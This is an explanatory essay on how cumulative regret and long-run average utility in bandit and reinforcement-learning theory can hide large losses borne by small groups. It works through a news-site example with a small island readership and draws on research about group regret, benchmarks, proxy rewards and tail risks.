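# How regret and long-run average utility can miss harm to a small group

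## What regret and long-run average utility measure

A learning policy, or learner, is a rule that picks an action for each person who arrives and changes its choices as results come in. News sites use learners to choose headlines, shops use them to set prices, and medical researchers use them to assign treatments in trials. The people who run a learner usually judge it by one of two measures. Cumulative regret is the total reward a benchmark would have collected over all rounds minus the total the learner collected. Long-run average utility is the average reward per round in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Both measures combine results across everyone, so a learner can score well even when a small group fares badly under it.

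### A learner at work

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) opens with the example of a news site where readers arrive one at a time. The site shows each reader one of several headlines, and the reader either clicks on it or doesn't. Suppose the site has two headlines to choose from, the day's lead story and the weather forecast. Suppose also that 98% of its readers live on the mainland and 2% live on an island where ferry service depends on the weather.

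Each arrival is a round, and the headline is the action, often called an "arm" in the literature. The reward is the number the learner records afterwards and is designed to maximize, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It may differ from the reader's welfare. For example, the reward is still 1 when an islander clicks on a scandal and misses the storm warning. The context is whatever the learner observes about the reader before choosing, such as location. A group's share is the fraction of all arrivals that belong to it, which is 0.02 for the islanders.

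The site gets a result only for the headline it shows. If it always shows the lead story, it can never find out that the weather does better. So it must sometimes explore, which means showing a headline that currently looks worse. The reader who gets that headline takes the risk that it really is worse, while later readers get most of the benefit.

Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. If the learner also sees a context, they call it a contextual bandit. According to Slivkins, the original application, despite the gambling name, was medical trials, where the aim was to gather useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

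In a bandit problem, today's action has no effect on who arrives tomorrow or what they want. In practice, it often does. A run of alarming headlines may drive subscribers away, and a drug changes the condition in which the patient returns. A Markov decision process models these effects using a set of states, such as a patient's vital signs, and a set of actions. Its dynamics give, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state and reward (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022, *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*).

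### Cumulative regret

For the plain bandit, Slivkins defines regret after $T$ rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Here $\mu(a)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn reader clicks on headline $a$, $a_t$ is the headline shown in round $t$, and $\mu^*$ is the click probability of the best headline. The formula uses these probabilities rather than actual clicks, so a run of lucky clicks does not directly lower a site's regret. Luck still affects which headlines the learner chooses later, so most theorems concern the expected value of $R(T)$.

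The benchmark in this formula is the best single headline for everybody. Let mainlanders click on the lead story with probability 0.50 and on the weather with probability 0.30, and islanders with probabilities 0.10 and 0.40. Averaged over all readers, the lead story gets 0.492 clicks per visit and the weather 0.302. A site that shows everyone the lead story therefore has zero regret, although every islander gets the wrong headline. A contextual benchmark changes this. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) uses the usual definition, in which $x_t$ is the context in round $t$ and $\mu^*(x_t)$ is the best expected reward available in that context:

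$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\mu^*(x_t) - \mu(x_t, a_t)\big].$$

Against this benchmark the same site, behaving exactly as before, loses 0.30 clicks on each island visit, or 6,000 clicks in a million visits. Hardt and Recht (2021) warn in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that the comparison policy may itself be poor, in which case a solution can have small regret and still not be much use. A regret figure therefore means little unless the benchmark is reported with it.

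A learner is "no-regret", or has "sublinear regret", if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round, $R(T)/T$, goes to zero. The name "no-regret" is misleading because total regret can still grow without limit. A site that keeps losing 0.006 clicks per visit forever has linear regret, so it is not no-regret.

Two growth rates of regret recur in the theory, and Hardt and Recht derive both from one simple learner. It chooses between two actions and is given the difference between their mean rewards, but not which mean is higher. It tries each action $m$ times, then commits to the one that earned more reward.

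With a gap of 0.1 and a million readers, the formula for $m$ gives 3,130 trials of each headline. Testing the worse headline loses 313 expected clicks, and the small risk of committing to the wrong one adds at most about 40 more, so regret is at most about 353 clicks. With ten million readers, the bound rises by only about 92 clicks. The bound grows logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in readers adds a fixed amount.

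The logarithmic bound gets worse as the gap shrinks, because a small difference takes many trials to detect. But each mistake also loses fewer clicks on average when the gap is small, so the worst case is an intermediate gap, roughly 0.0033 for a million readers. Hardt and Recht show that, whatever the gap, this learner's regret stays below $2.5\sqrt{T}$ plus the gap itself, or about 2,500 clicks for a million readers. With square-root growth, quadrupling the number of readers doubles the regret and halves the loss per reader.

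In practice, the gap is rarely known. If the length of the trial period has to be fixed in advance without knowing the gap, the guarantee weakens and allows regret to grow at the rate $T^{2/3}$. Slivkins describes a better method, successive elimination, which keeps alternating the headlines and drops one as soon as the highest plausible estimate of its click rate falls below the lowest plausible estimate for another. This method recovers the square-root rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

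### Long-run average and discounted utility

When actions change what comes next, theorists often turn to the long-run average. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) gives the standard formula for a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. Any fixed stretch of early rounds drops out of the limit, or, in the phrase of *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025), "transient effects vanish".

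If a learner's regret against the best policy is sublinear, its regret per round goes to zero. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that the learner's average reward then converges to the best achievable average, so a no-regret learner is also optimal on long-run average utility. However, knowing that a learner's long-run average utility is optimal doesn't tell us how fast it converged.

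*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) assumes that the best achievable average is the same from every starting state. Without this assumption, a learner might enter a state, before it knows better, from which it can never do as well again. Its regret against a policy that avoided that state would then grow linearly. For the news site, this means assuming that no mistake loses subscribers for good.

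Discounted utility weights rewards by how soon they come. A reward $t$ rounds ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred rounds ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. If the rounds are successive days in one patient's treatment, this is an ordinary preference for earlier benefits. If each round is a different person, the hundredth person after the first counts for about 37% as much as the first, only because they arrived later. The long-run average, by contrast, is unaffected by what happens to any finite number of early arrivals.

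The discounted sum of rewards and the long-run average both give little weight to a state that rarely comes up, however bad things are in it. For small groups, this similarity matters more than the differences between the two criteria. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) rewrites the discounted sum as an average of rewards over states, with each state weighted by the discounted fraction of time the policy spends in it. The long-run average has the same structure but uses undiscounted fractions.

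### Splitting the total by group

Regret has the same structure, and here the arithmetic is exact. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, define the group regret of a group $g$ by adding up the loss only over the rounds in which a member of $g$ arrives. Each arrival belongs to exactly one group, so each round's loss enters exactly one group's sum, and the sums add up to the total with nothing left over. Write $p_g$ for the group's share and $\ell_g$ for its average loss per visit. The group then makes $p_g T$ visits in expectation, and

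$$R(T) = \sum_g R_g(T) = \sum_g p_g \, T \, \ell_g.$$

Suppose the news site now runs a learner that uses location, and that over a million visits its losses compared with the best headline for each reader are as follows.

| Group | Share | Visits | Loss per visit (clicks) | Group regret (clicks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainlanders | 98% | 980,000 | 0.001 | 980 |
| Islanders | 2% | 20,000 | 0.050 | 1,000 |
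| Everyone | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.00198 | 1,980 |

The islanders lose fifty times as much per visit as the mainlanders, and their losses make up just over half of the total. If every reader lost 0.00198 clicks per visit, the total would be the same 1,980. The total determines only the weighted average of the $\ell_g$, so a heavy loss for a few people can produce the same total as a slight loss for everyone.

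The groups must cover everyone without overlapping for their losses to add up to the total. If a reader can be both an islander and a pensioner, her loss is counted twice, and the group figures add up to more than the total. The benchmark also affects whether one person's gain can cancel another's loss in the total. When the benchmark is the best action for each arriving person, no expected loss can be negative. When it is the best single headline, an islander who gets the weather contributes −0.30, which can offset other people's losses.

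Long-run average utility is likewise the sum of each group's share times its average reward, provided that the shares and averages converge.

### Harmed compared with what?

Under this learner, the islanders click on 35% of their visits. Whether that counts as harm depends on the baseline used for comparison, and the literature contains at least three candidates.

The most demanding baseline is the best action available to the group. For islanders that is the weather, at 0.40, so they are 0.05 short. Group regret uses this comparison. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) uses it to define "minority regret" as the portion of regret that the minority experiences. The baseline counts every avoidable loss, but it also counts losses that no learner could have avoided, because nobody knew at the outset that islanders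 prefer the weather. A small shortfall is a normal result of learning what the group prefers.

We can instead compare the group's result with what it would have got if the same learner had served it alone. Suppose that a site with only island readers would have reached 0.38. Then 0.03 of the shortfall comes from sharing the learner with the mainland, and the islanders would have lost the other 0.02 anyway while the learner was learning. Similarly, Baek and Farias measure each group's gain from a shared learner against the lowest regret that the group could have achieved on its own. Raghavan and colleagues prove that sharing a learner can hurt a minority, even though more readers bring more data. For one standard algorithm, they construct a case in which the minority does much better alone, and a slight variation in which it does much better sharing the learner.

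The remaining comparison is with having no learning policy. If the editors used to show everybody the lead story, islanders clicked 10% of the time, and the learner has made them clearly better off by more than tripling that rate. If the editors instead ran an island edition led by the weather, islanders clicked 40% of the time, and the learner has made them worse off. Unlike the other two comparisons, this one depends on what the editors did before, but it is also the closest to what people ordinarily mean when they say that a change made someone worse off.

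Research on conservative bandits builds this third comparison into the learner. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the baseline is the company's existing strategy, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets the fraction of that strategy's performance the learner may give up. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) recommends the approach for uses such as health care, where losses beyond the baseline are intolerable.

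A floor on cumulative reward protects only the total. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the lead story as the baseline, the news site must collect about 443 expected clicks per thousand visits. The mainlanders alone can supply 490, so the site can meet the floor even if nobody else clicks. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead imposes the floor in every round. When each round is a different person, this protects each person's expected reward, as long as the learner knows what the baseline would have given that person.

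### Why the totals became standard

The totals have real merits, and it would be unfair to treat their popularity as an oversight.

Neither regret nor long-run average utility requires group labels. A site can add up its clicks without knowing where anyone lives or deciding which groups matter. Regret does depend on a benchmark that a working site doesn't know. But the benchmark is the same for two learners facing the same problem, so ranking them by regret is the same as ranking them by total expected reward. Slivkins gives another reason to subtract a benchmark, which is that some problems allow higher rewards than others, and a raw total would penalize a learner for having dull headlines.

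Both measures also count everyone's reward equally. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* that, in a drug trial where each round is a new patient, average regret treats the learner's performance as the average welfare of the patients. Baek and Farias call the policy that minimizes total regret the utilitarian solution. Counting rewards equally is an ethical position, and there is a respectable argument for it. Someone who did not know whether she would be an islander or a mainlander, and who cared only about her expected reward, would pick the policy with the highest total.

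Regret and long-run average utility also permit precise theorems. With $K$ actions over $T$ rounds, successive elimination guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, whatever the actions' mean rewards. Barman and colleagues cite the result that no algorithm can guarantee an average regret per round below the order of $\sqrt{K/T}$. Few criteria for judging decisions about people have such a complete answer to how well a learner can do in the worst case, since these two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor.

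Barman and colleagues note that average welfare can be high even if a trial treats an initial set of patients inconsiderately. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, note that it may permit large disparities between users. Both teams replace the ordinary average with one that gives more weight to low rewards. Gajane and colleagues say that it is easy to construct learners with optimal regret but unacceptable fairness results.

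How much this matters depends on what a unit of reward represents. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes regret as an average-case measure, well suited to long-running systems that can tolerate occasional mistakes. The formula for regret is the same whether the system picks headlines or medical treatments. A reader shown the wrong headline loses a few seconds, but a clinical trial, in Steier's example, cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges.

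## Checking how much harm a low regret figure allows

A learner can have low regret and still give every member of some group the wrong action on every visit. The group may be so small that its losses add little to the total regret. The benchmark may give the group the same wrong action, so the comparison shows no loss. The reward may not reflect the harm. Since most theorems concern expected regret, a disaster that happens in only a few runs may barely change the average.

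### How small a group a bound can miss

Suppose that a group with share $p$ loses $D$ per visit compared with the best action for its members. Over $T$ visits it adds $pDT$ to regret in expectation. Suppose also that a theorem caps the learner's total regret at $C\sqrt{T}$, where $C$ is a constant. When the benchmark is the best action for each arriving person, no group's regret can be negative, so no group can add more than the total. The cap therefore rules the harm out if $pDT$ is larger than $C\sqrt{T}$. Otherwise the harm is compatible with the cap, which happens when

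$$p \le \frac{C}{D\sqrt{T}}.$$

Let $C = 1$ and $D = 1$, the largest possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a million visits, the cap is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.1%. A group of that size makes 1,000 visits, and the learner can choose the worst action on all of them if it makes no mistakes with anyone else. With a hundred million visits, the same group makes 100,000 visits. Choosing the worst action on all of them would add 100,000 to regret, which the cap of 10,000 rules out.

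| Visits | Cap on regret | Largest share that can lose 1 on every visit | Visits from that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The last two columns show that a longer horizon shrinks the share that can go unnoticed but increases the number of visits that can go wrong, which is $C\sqrt{T}/D$.

Real guarantees usually have a larger $C$. The simplest contextual learner in Slivkins runs a separate bandit algorithm for each context. With $K$ actions and $|\mathcal{X}|$ contexts, its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT|\mathcal{X}|\ln T}$. For the news site, with two headlines, two locations and a million visits, this bound is about 7,400 clicks if we set the unspecified constant to 1. Showing islanders the lead story, which is the wrong headline for them, on every visit loses 6,000 clicks, so the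 site could do this and still stay within the bound. If the site distinguished a hundred towns, the bound would rise to about 52,600 clicks, and a group with 5% of all visits could lose a full click on every visit.

The same inequality also gives an auditor a ceiling on each group's average loss. In the earlier table, the site's learner lost 1,980 clicks in total. From that total alone, the auditor could conclude that islanders lost at most 0.099 clicks per visit and mainlanders at most about 0.002. The true island figure was 0.050. The ceiling is looser for the small group than for the large one because the total is divided by fewer visits.

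Better algorithms can reduce this slack but can't remove it. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, describe a classic result by Lai and Robbins. If a learner does reasonably well on every problem in a given class, its expected regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Any cap on that regret must therefore grow too, and so does the number of bad visits that could fit under it.

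### What "no regret" rules out

If the benchmark is the best action for each context, a no-regret learner can't exclude anyone for good. Suppose that a group keeps a fixed share $p$ and loses at least $D$ per visit on average, forever. Regret per round then never falls below $pD$, so the learner isn't no-regret. The argument also covers groups that nobody thought to list, as long as the contexts distinguish them.

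However, this result concerns only the limit. With a cap of $C\sqrt{T}$, a group's average loss is guaranteed to fall below $D$ only after $(C/pD)^2$ total visits, where $p$ is the group's share of visits. For $C = D = 1$, that is a million visits for a 0.1% group and a hundred million for a 0.01% group. A group a tenth of the size may wait a hundred times as long, through ten times as many of its own visits.

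A real site may never get that far. Slivkins describes a simple news site that receives 100 users per second and whose readers' tastes stay roughly stable for a week. The site gets about 60 million visits in that week, so the threshold is about 0.013% of visits, or 7,800. Click rates then change, and the learner has to start learning again.

The argument also holds only if the group's share stays fixed. Suppose mainland readership grows much faster than island readership, so that only $\sqrt{T}$ of the first $T$ visits are from islanders. A learner could choose the worst action for every islander and still have regret of only $\sqrt{T}$. Its regret per round would go to zero even though islanders keep arriving.

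Bad service may itself cause the decline, since people who get nothing from a site tend to stop visiting. People who don't arrive add nothing to regret. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026) give an extreme version as a thought experiment in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*. If a learner could choose who arrives, it could pick the same context every round, learn the best action for it, and achieve low cumulative regret without learning how to serve anyone else.

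A different problem arises if new groups keep appearing and each vanishes after 100 visits. Under a regret cap of 1,000 for the first million visits, the learner can fail ten of these groups on every visit. By a hundred million visits, it can have failed a hundred groups this way. The harm to each group ends only because the group vanishes.

The guarantee stops being useful if new contexts keep arriving often enough. With one new context for every 100 visits, a million visits bring 10,000 contexts, and the cap on regret for Slivkins's simple learner rises to about 526,000, more than half of the largest regret possible.

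### What learners do with small groups

A learner with a $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee won't necessarily mistreat a 0.1% group. The cap has to hold for the hardest problem in a large class, and most problems are easier. For example, the learner that runs a separate algorithm for each context has regret at most of order $\sqrt{Kn\ln T}$ on a context with $n$ visits. With two actions and 1,000 visits out of a million, that is about 166, again with the constant set to 1, so this learner can't lose 1 on each of the 1,000 visits. You can't tell this from its total guarantee alone, because adding up the caps discards the limit for each context.

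Small groups still tend to do worse because they supply less data. In *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits*, Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026) study an experimenter who tests $n$ treatments on $T$ people and then recommends one treatment for each subpopulation. They measure simple regret, which is the average loss from the final recommendations and ignores losses during the experiment. Like cumulative regret, it weights each group's loss by the group's share of the population.

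If test subjects arrive at random, a group with share $p$ supplies about $pT$ of them. In the hardest problems, its loss per person is of order $\sqrt{n/(pT)}$, and its contribution to the total is of order $\sqrt{pn/T}$. A smaller group therefore loses more per person but contributes less to the total. A 0.1% group loses about 31 times as much per person as a 98% group and contributes about one thirty-first as much.

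Shahverdikondori and colleagues also consider an experimenter who can choose whom to recruit. To minimize simple regret in the worst case, she should recruit from each group in proportion to $p^{2/3}$. In a population split 99.9% to 0.1%, the small group would get about 1% of the places, ten times its share. So an experimenter who cared only about the share-weighted total would still oversample a small group. But these results require enough subjects from every group. For two groups and a million subjects, one of the conditions requires about 365 from each.

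*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports simulations in which a learner had 50,000 rounds to choose among classifiers. The smaller of two subgroups made up between a half and a hundredth of arrivals, and a hundredth is about 500 people. With Thompson sampling, a standard method, regret rose as the smaller subgroup's share fell, apart from a small dip on two datasets. At the smallest shares on three datasets, none of the methods had converged because so few members of the subgroup arrived. The paper reports regret per example over the whole stream. This is evidence of slow learning, but it doesn't measure how much of the loss fell on the smaller subgroup.

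### Benchmarks that make the same mistake

More data doesn't help if the benchmark also gives the group the wrong action, as the best single headline did for the islanders. The loss can be larger than it was for them. Suppose that 99% of visitors get an average reward of 0.8 from action A and 0.5 from action B, while the other 1% get 0 from A and 1 from B. Always choosing A averages 0.792 and always choosing B averages 0.505, so a learner that always chooses A has zero regret against the best single action. Giving each group its best action would average 0.802. Over a million visits, the difference adds up to a reward of 10,000, all of it lost by the 1%.

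The group also doesn't have to be small. A remains the best single action as long as the majority gains at least as much from it in total as the minority loses, or $0.3(1-p) \ge p$. This holds for any minority of up to 23%, so regret could be zero even with that many visitors never getting anything.

Few researchers would use a single action as the benchmark when contexts are available. But learning the best action for every context takes too long when there are many, so researchers often compare the learner with the best policy in a fixed class, such as a set of decision trees. Slivkins says that restricting the benchmark makes the problem tractable. For a class of $|\Pi|$ policies, the regret cap is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln|\Pi|}$, however many contexts there are. With two actions, a thousand policies and a million visits, that is about 3,700, compared with 52,600 for the site that learns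 about a hundred towns separately. The cap is lower partly because the benchmark is easier to match. If none of the thousand policies uses location, a town's special needs don't affect the benchmark's choice of action for that town.

*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which regret against the best policy in a class grows only as fast as $\log^2 T$, without assuming that any policy in the class takes the best action in every context. In one of its examples, there are two actions, and every policy in the class must choose each of them with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 5%, the best policy in the class takes the worse action 5% of the time. With a gap of 0.3 between the actions, that policy loses 15,000 per million visits compared with always taking the better action, and best-in-class regret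 counts none of this loss.

Sometimes the learner can't observe the group at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Latent Heterogeneity*, consider a shop that sends coupons to customers of two hidden types. They define two kinds of regret for it:

- "Strong regret" compares the shop with an oracle that knows each customer's actual type.
- "Regular regret" compares it with an oracle that knows only the probability of each type given the customer's profile, and treats every customer as the likelier type.

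Their algorithm's regular regret is sublinear, but its strong regret isn't, because no amount of data reveals a type that is partly random. They also show that algorithms which ignore the hidden types keep losing a constant amount per customer on average.

The regular oracle can be a poor guide to whether the minority type is doing well. Suppose that, among customers with the same profile, 60% do better with coupon A by 0.1 and 40% do better with coupon B by 1. The oracle sends everyone A, although B would earn 0.34 more per customer. A shop that copies the oracle has zero regular regret. But it would be unfair to blame the shop for all of its strong regret, since some of that loss is unavoidable. Reporting both regular and strong regret helps, because the difference between them is the loss from not knowing people's types.

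In *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, Blum and Lykouris (2019) choose a separate benchmark for each group from a fixed class of rules. They call a rule unfair to a group if another rule in the class does significantly better on that group's members. In the example with actions A and B, "always choose A" is unfair to the 1% because "always choose B" does significantly better for them.

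Even a guarantee for each group can be too weak to help a small one. Blum and Lykouris also study decisions such as loans, where the lender learns whether someone would have repaid only by lending to them. One of their methods for this setting caps a group's regret at the order of $T^{1/6}\sqrt{T_g}$, where $T$ is the total number of visits and $T_g$ is the number from that group. If we ignore constants and a logarithmic factor, this cap is higher than the group's largest possible loss when the group makes fewer than $T^{1/3}$ visits, which is 100 when there are a million visits in total. They acknowledge that the dependence on total population makes the result less meaningful for small groups.

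### Rewards that leave the harm out

The $D$ in the threshold formula is the loss the learner records. When an islander clicks on a scandal and misses the storm warning, the recorded loss is zero, so the harm doesn't show up in regret however large the group is. If the scandal gets more clicks than the warning, showing the warning adds to regret, and the learner lowers its regret by withholding it.

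A reward can also undercount a group's losses. Slivkins notes that a site may give some clicks more weight than others, depending on the user's demographics. If the site counts each islander's click as a tenth of a click, $D$ falls tenfold and the share that can go unnoticed rises tenfold. In the million-visit example with $C = 1$ and a true loss of 1, that share rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Usually the reward is a stand-in for something that takes longer to measure. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) tests this on a Spotify recommendation problem with 200 shows, where the aim was to build lasting listening habits. One learner maximized only whether the listener returned to a show the day after discovering it. In simulations, it appeared to be the only learner tested whose regret on the true reward was not sublinear. Someone who calculated its regret from next-day returns alone could easily have missed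 the problem.

The gap between reward and welfare can be larger for some groups than for others. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a system that predicts which changes to a conversational AI deserve a live experiment. Its main label records whether a user returns within six hours, and is the same whether they return because the assistant helped or because it didn't. The paper warns that a change could help an underrepresented group, barely affect total engagement, and never reach an experiment. None of the reported metrics would show this. The data don't separate users by language, locale or population, so the paper makes no claims about subgroups and recommends against treating the prediction as a measure of welfare.

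Slivkins advises sites to log the whole outcome, including how long someone spends reading, and to consider several reward metrics at once as a safeguard. A site can later use the log to recalculate a policy's results under a different reward, but it can't measure a harm that nobody recorded.

### Averages over runs

Expected regret averages over a learner's possible runs as well as over people. If the learner mistreats a group in only a fraction $q$ of runs, the group adds $qpDT$ to expected regret. The threshold then applies to the product $qp$ instead of $p$ alone. With a million visits and an expected regret of at most 1,000, a 10% group could lose 1 on every visit in one run out of a hundred, or all visitors could lose 1 on every visit in one run out of a thousand. A clinical trial normally happens only once, so the people in an unlucky run get no benefit from the lucky runs that could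 have happened instead.

Fan and Glynn show that such runs are a predictable feature of algorithms that achieve the lowest expected regret Lai and Robbins's result allows. For many kinds of reward, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ is roughly $1/x$ over a wide range of $x$, so a run whose regret is proportional to $T$ has a probability of roughly $1/T$. Such runs therefore add only a roughly constant amount to expected regret, a small part of a total that grows with $\log T$.

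The most likely cause is that the best action happens to give below-average results the first few times the learner tries it, so the learner concludes that it's worse than the others and rarely tries it again. In the same way, a learner can permanently underestimate how much an action helps one group.

This matters more for small groups. If a learner runs a separate algorithm for each group, the relevant $T$ is the group's own number of visits. The probability of near-total failure is then very roughly one in a million for a group with a million visits, and one in a thousand for a group with a thousand. A service with a thousand groups of a thousand visits each might, on average, fail about one of them almost completely. These are order-of-magnitude figures at best, because the theorem describes only how the probability scales as $T$ grows.

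The $1/x$ rule doesn't hold for every kind of reward. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, show that the condition behind it fails for some common classes, including rewards within fixed limits, such as clicks. For the islanders' click rates of 0.40 and 0.10, the general formula gives a probability that falls roughly as $x^{-4.8}$, so a disastrous run is very unlikely. For rates of 0.11 and 0.10, it falls roughly as $x^{-1.1}$, but each mistake loses only 0.01 clicks. The risk is more serious for an outcome that varies continuously, such as a patient's blood pressure. Panda and Agrawal call expected regret a "coarse summary" and give the example of a clinical trial in which a rare run exposes many patients to an inferior treatment.

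Fan and Glynn show that doubling the amount of exploration lowers the probability of these runs from roughly $1/x$ to roughly $1/x^2$ or less, but raises regret in ordinary runs. For the group with a thousand visits, the chance of failure falls from roughly one in a thousand to roughly one in a million.

They also show that the usual guarantee can fail if the best action's results vary more than the algorithm's designers assumed. Expected regret can then grow almost in proportion to $T$. A designer who estimates variability from the majority could underestimate it for a minority whose results are more erratic.

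Some theorems, such as those of Girard and colleagues, cap regret with high probability rather than on average over runs. A cap that holds in 99.9% of runs still limits only total regret, so the threshold for small groups applies within those runs. Uniform-PAC guarantees instead limit how many errors of each size can occur.

### When a small total is a small harm

A good reply to the threshold argument is that a group whose losses stay under a low cap can't have lost much in total. A thousand visits that each lose 1 add up to the same loss as a million visits that each lose 0.001. If the second case wouldn't bother us, perhaps the first shouldn't either.

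Removing the small group's losses could also require much more data. Brunskill and colleagues say they are "okay with using a suboptimal arm in some rare contexts" if the policy does well on average, because finding the best action in every context might take many more samples. In the earlier headline example, the learner needed 3,130 trials of each headline to handle a gap of 0.1. A group that makes only 100 visits can't supply that many, so some of the group's loss is unavoidable unless the learner can use evidence from other groups.

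This reply is convincing for headlines, but it depends on several assumptions. One is that the reward measures how well people fare, on a scale that means the same for everyone. Another is that the benchmark is the best action for each person, since a weaker benchmark would leave some losses out of the total. A third is that the harm ends with the visit. If someone loses their home because of a wrong loan decision, the reward has to include the later consequences too.

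The most contentious assumption is that a unit of loss matters equally whoever bears it, and however much that person has already lost. Suppose the reward for a treatment policy is 1 if a patient survives and 0 otherwise. In one version, the policy adds 0.001 to the risk of death for each of a million patients. In another, it kills all 1,000 members of a small group, who would otherwise have lived, and affects nobody else. About 1,000 additional people die either way, and regret is the same. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths should be indifferent between the two, but someone who thinks people have a claim to a fair share of the risk should object more to the second, because the small group bears all of it. One way to include this concern in the objective is to use a welfare score that gives more weight to low rewards.

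Finally, regret measures the total loss across visits, not how that loss is divided among people. A thousand lost clicks could mean that a thousand readers each saw one dull headline, or that one reader saw a dull headline every day for almost three years. The difference could be much more serious for a patient who returns for repeated treatment.

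## Checking what a long-run average leaves out

A learner can reach the best possible long-run average utility after harming a great many people, because the limit gives no weight to harm that eventually stops. If people start in different circumstances and stay in them, a single average blends their results. If the average covers only current users, it can rise because badly served people have left.

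### Harm that ends

Suppose one policy gives its first million users a reward of 0 and everyone after them a reward of 1, while another gives everyone 1. The first policy's average is 0.9 after ten million users and 0.999 after a billion. In the limit it is 1, so the two policies have the same long-run average. Even failures that never stop can have no effect on the long-run average if they become rare enough, as with the islanders whose share of visits kept shrinking.

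Theorists call a policy's long-run average its "gain". Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe gain as "often too asymptotic". According to *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), policies with the best gain may not suit practical use for this reason.

The usual remedy is a tie-breaker called the bias. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines it as

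$$b^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t - g^{\pi}\big)\right],$$

where $g^{\pi}$ is the gain of policy $\pi$ and $s$ is the starting state. The sum records how far rewards fall below or rise above the policy's own long-run level. For the policy that fails its first million users, the bias is −1,000,000. For the policy that never fails anyone, it is 0. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among all policies with the highest gain, so this criterion picks the second policy.

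David Blackwell proposed a stricter test in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted utility for every discount factor close enough to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain how the two tests are related by splitting discounted utility into parts:

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \frac{g^{\pi}}{1-\gamma} + b^{\pi} + e(\gamma),$$

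where $e(\gamma)$ shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The first term then grows without limit, so the gain decides. If two policies have the same gain, the bias decides, and if they also have the same bias, the small terms inside $e(\gamma)$ do.

Both tests consider early harm only when gains are exactly equal. Suppose the second policy gives everyone 0.9999 instead of 1. The policy that fails its first million users now has the higher gain and wins under all these criteria. But its total reward doesn't catch up until the ten-billionth user, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. This strict ordering can be useful elsewhere, as in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the aim is to find the policy with the shortest responses among those with the highest accuracy. But it handles severe harm poorly, since no amount of early harm can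 outweigh even the smallest permanent improvement.

It may also be impossible to confirm from data that two policies have the same long-run average. In an example from Boone and Tuynman, one policy earns 2 per round in the long run and another earns $2+\theta$, where $\theta$ is unknown and may be 0. If $\theta$ is exactly 0, the first policy is better because of its early rewards, but no statistical test can establish that a number is exactly 0. The chance that their algorithm recommends the wrong policy goes to zero over time, but in a case like this the algorithm can never certify that its current answer is right.

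Bias is better suited to comparing fixed policies than learners. For a no-regret learner in a plain bandit problem, the sum in the bias formula equals the negative of its expected regret. That regret grows without bound for every reasonable learner, so the sum has no finite limit and can't rank two learners. We can instead compare their regret over a stated number of rounds. Bias is also a total, so one group's early gains can cancel out another group's early losses.

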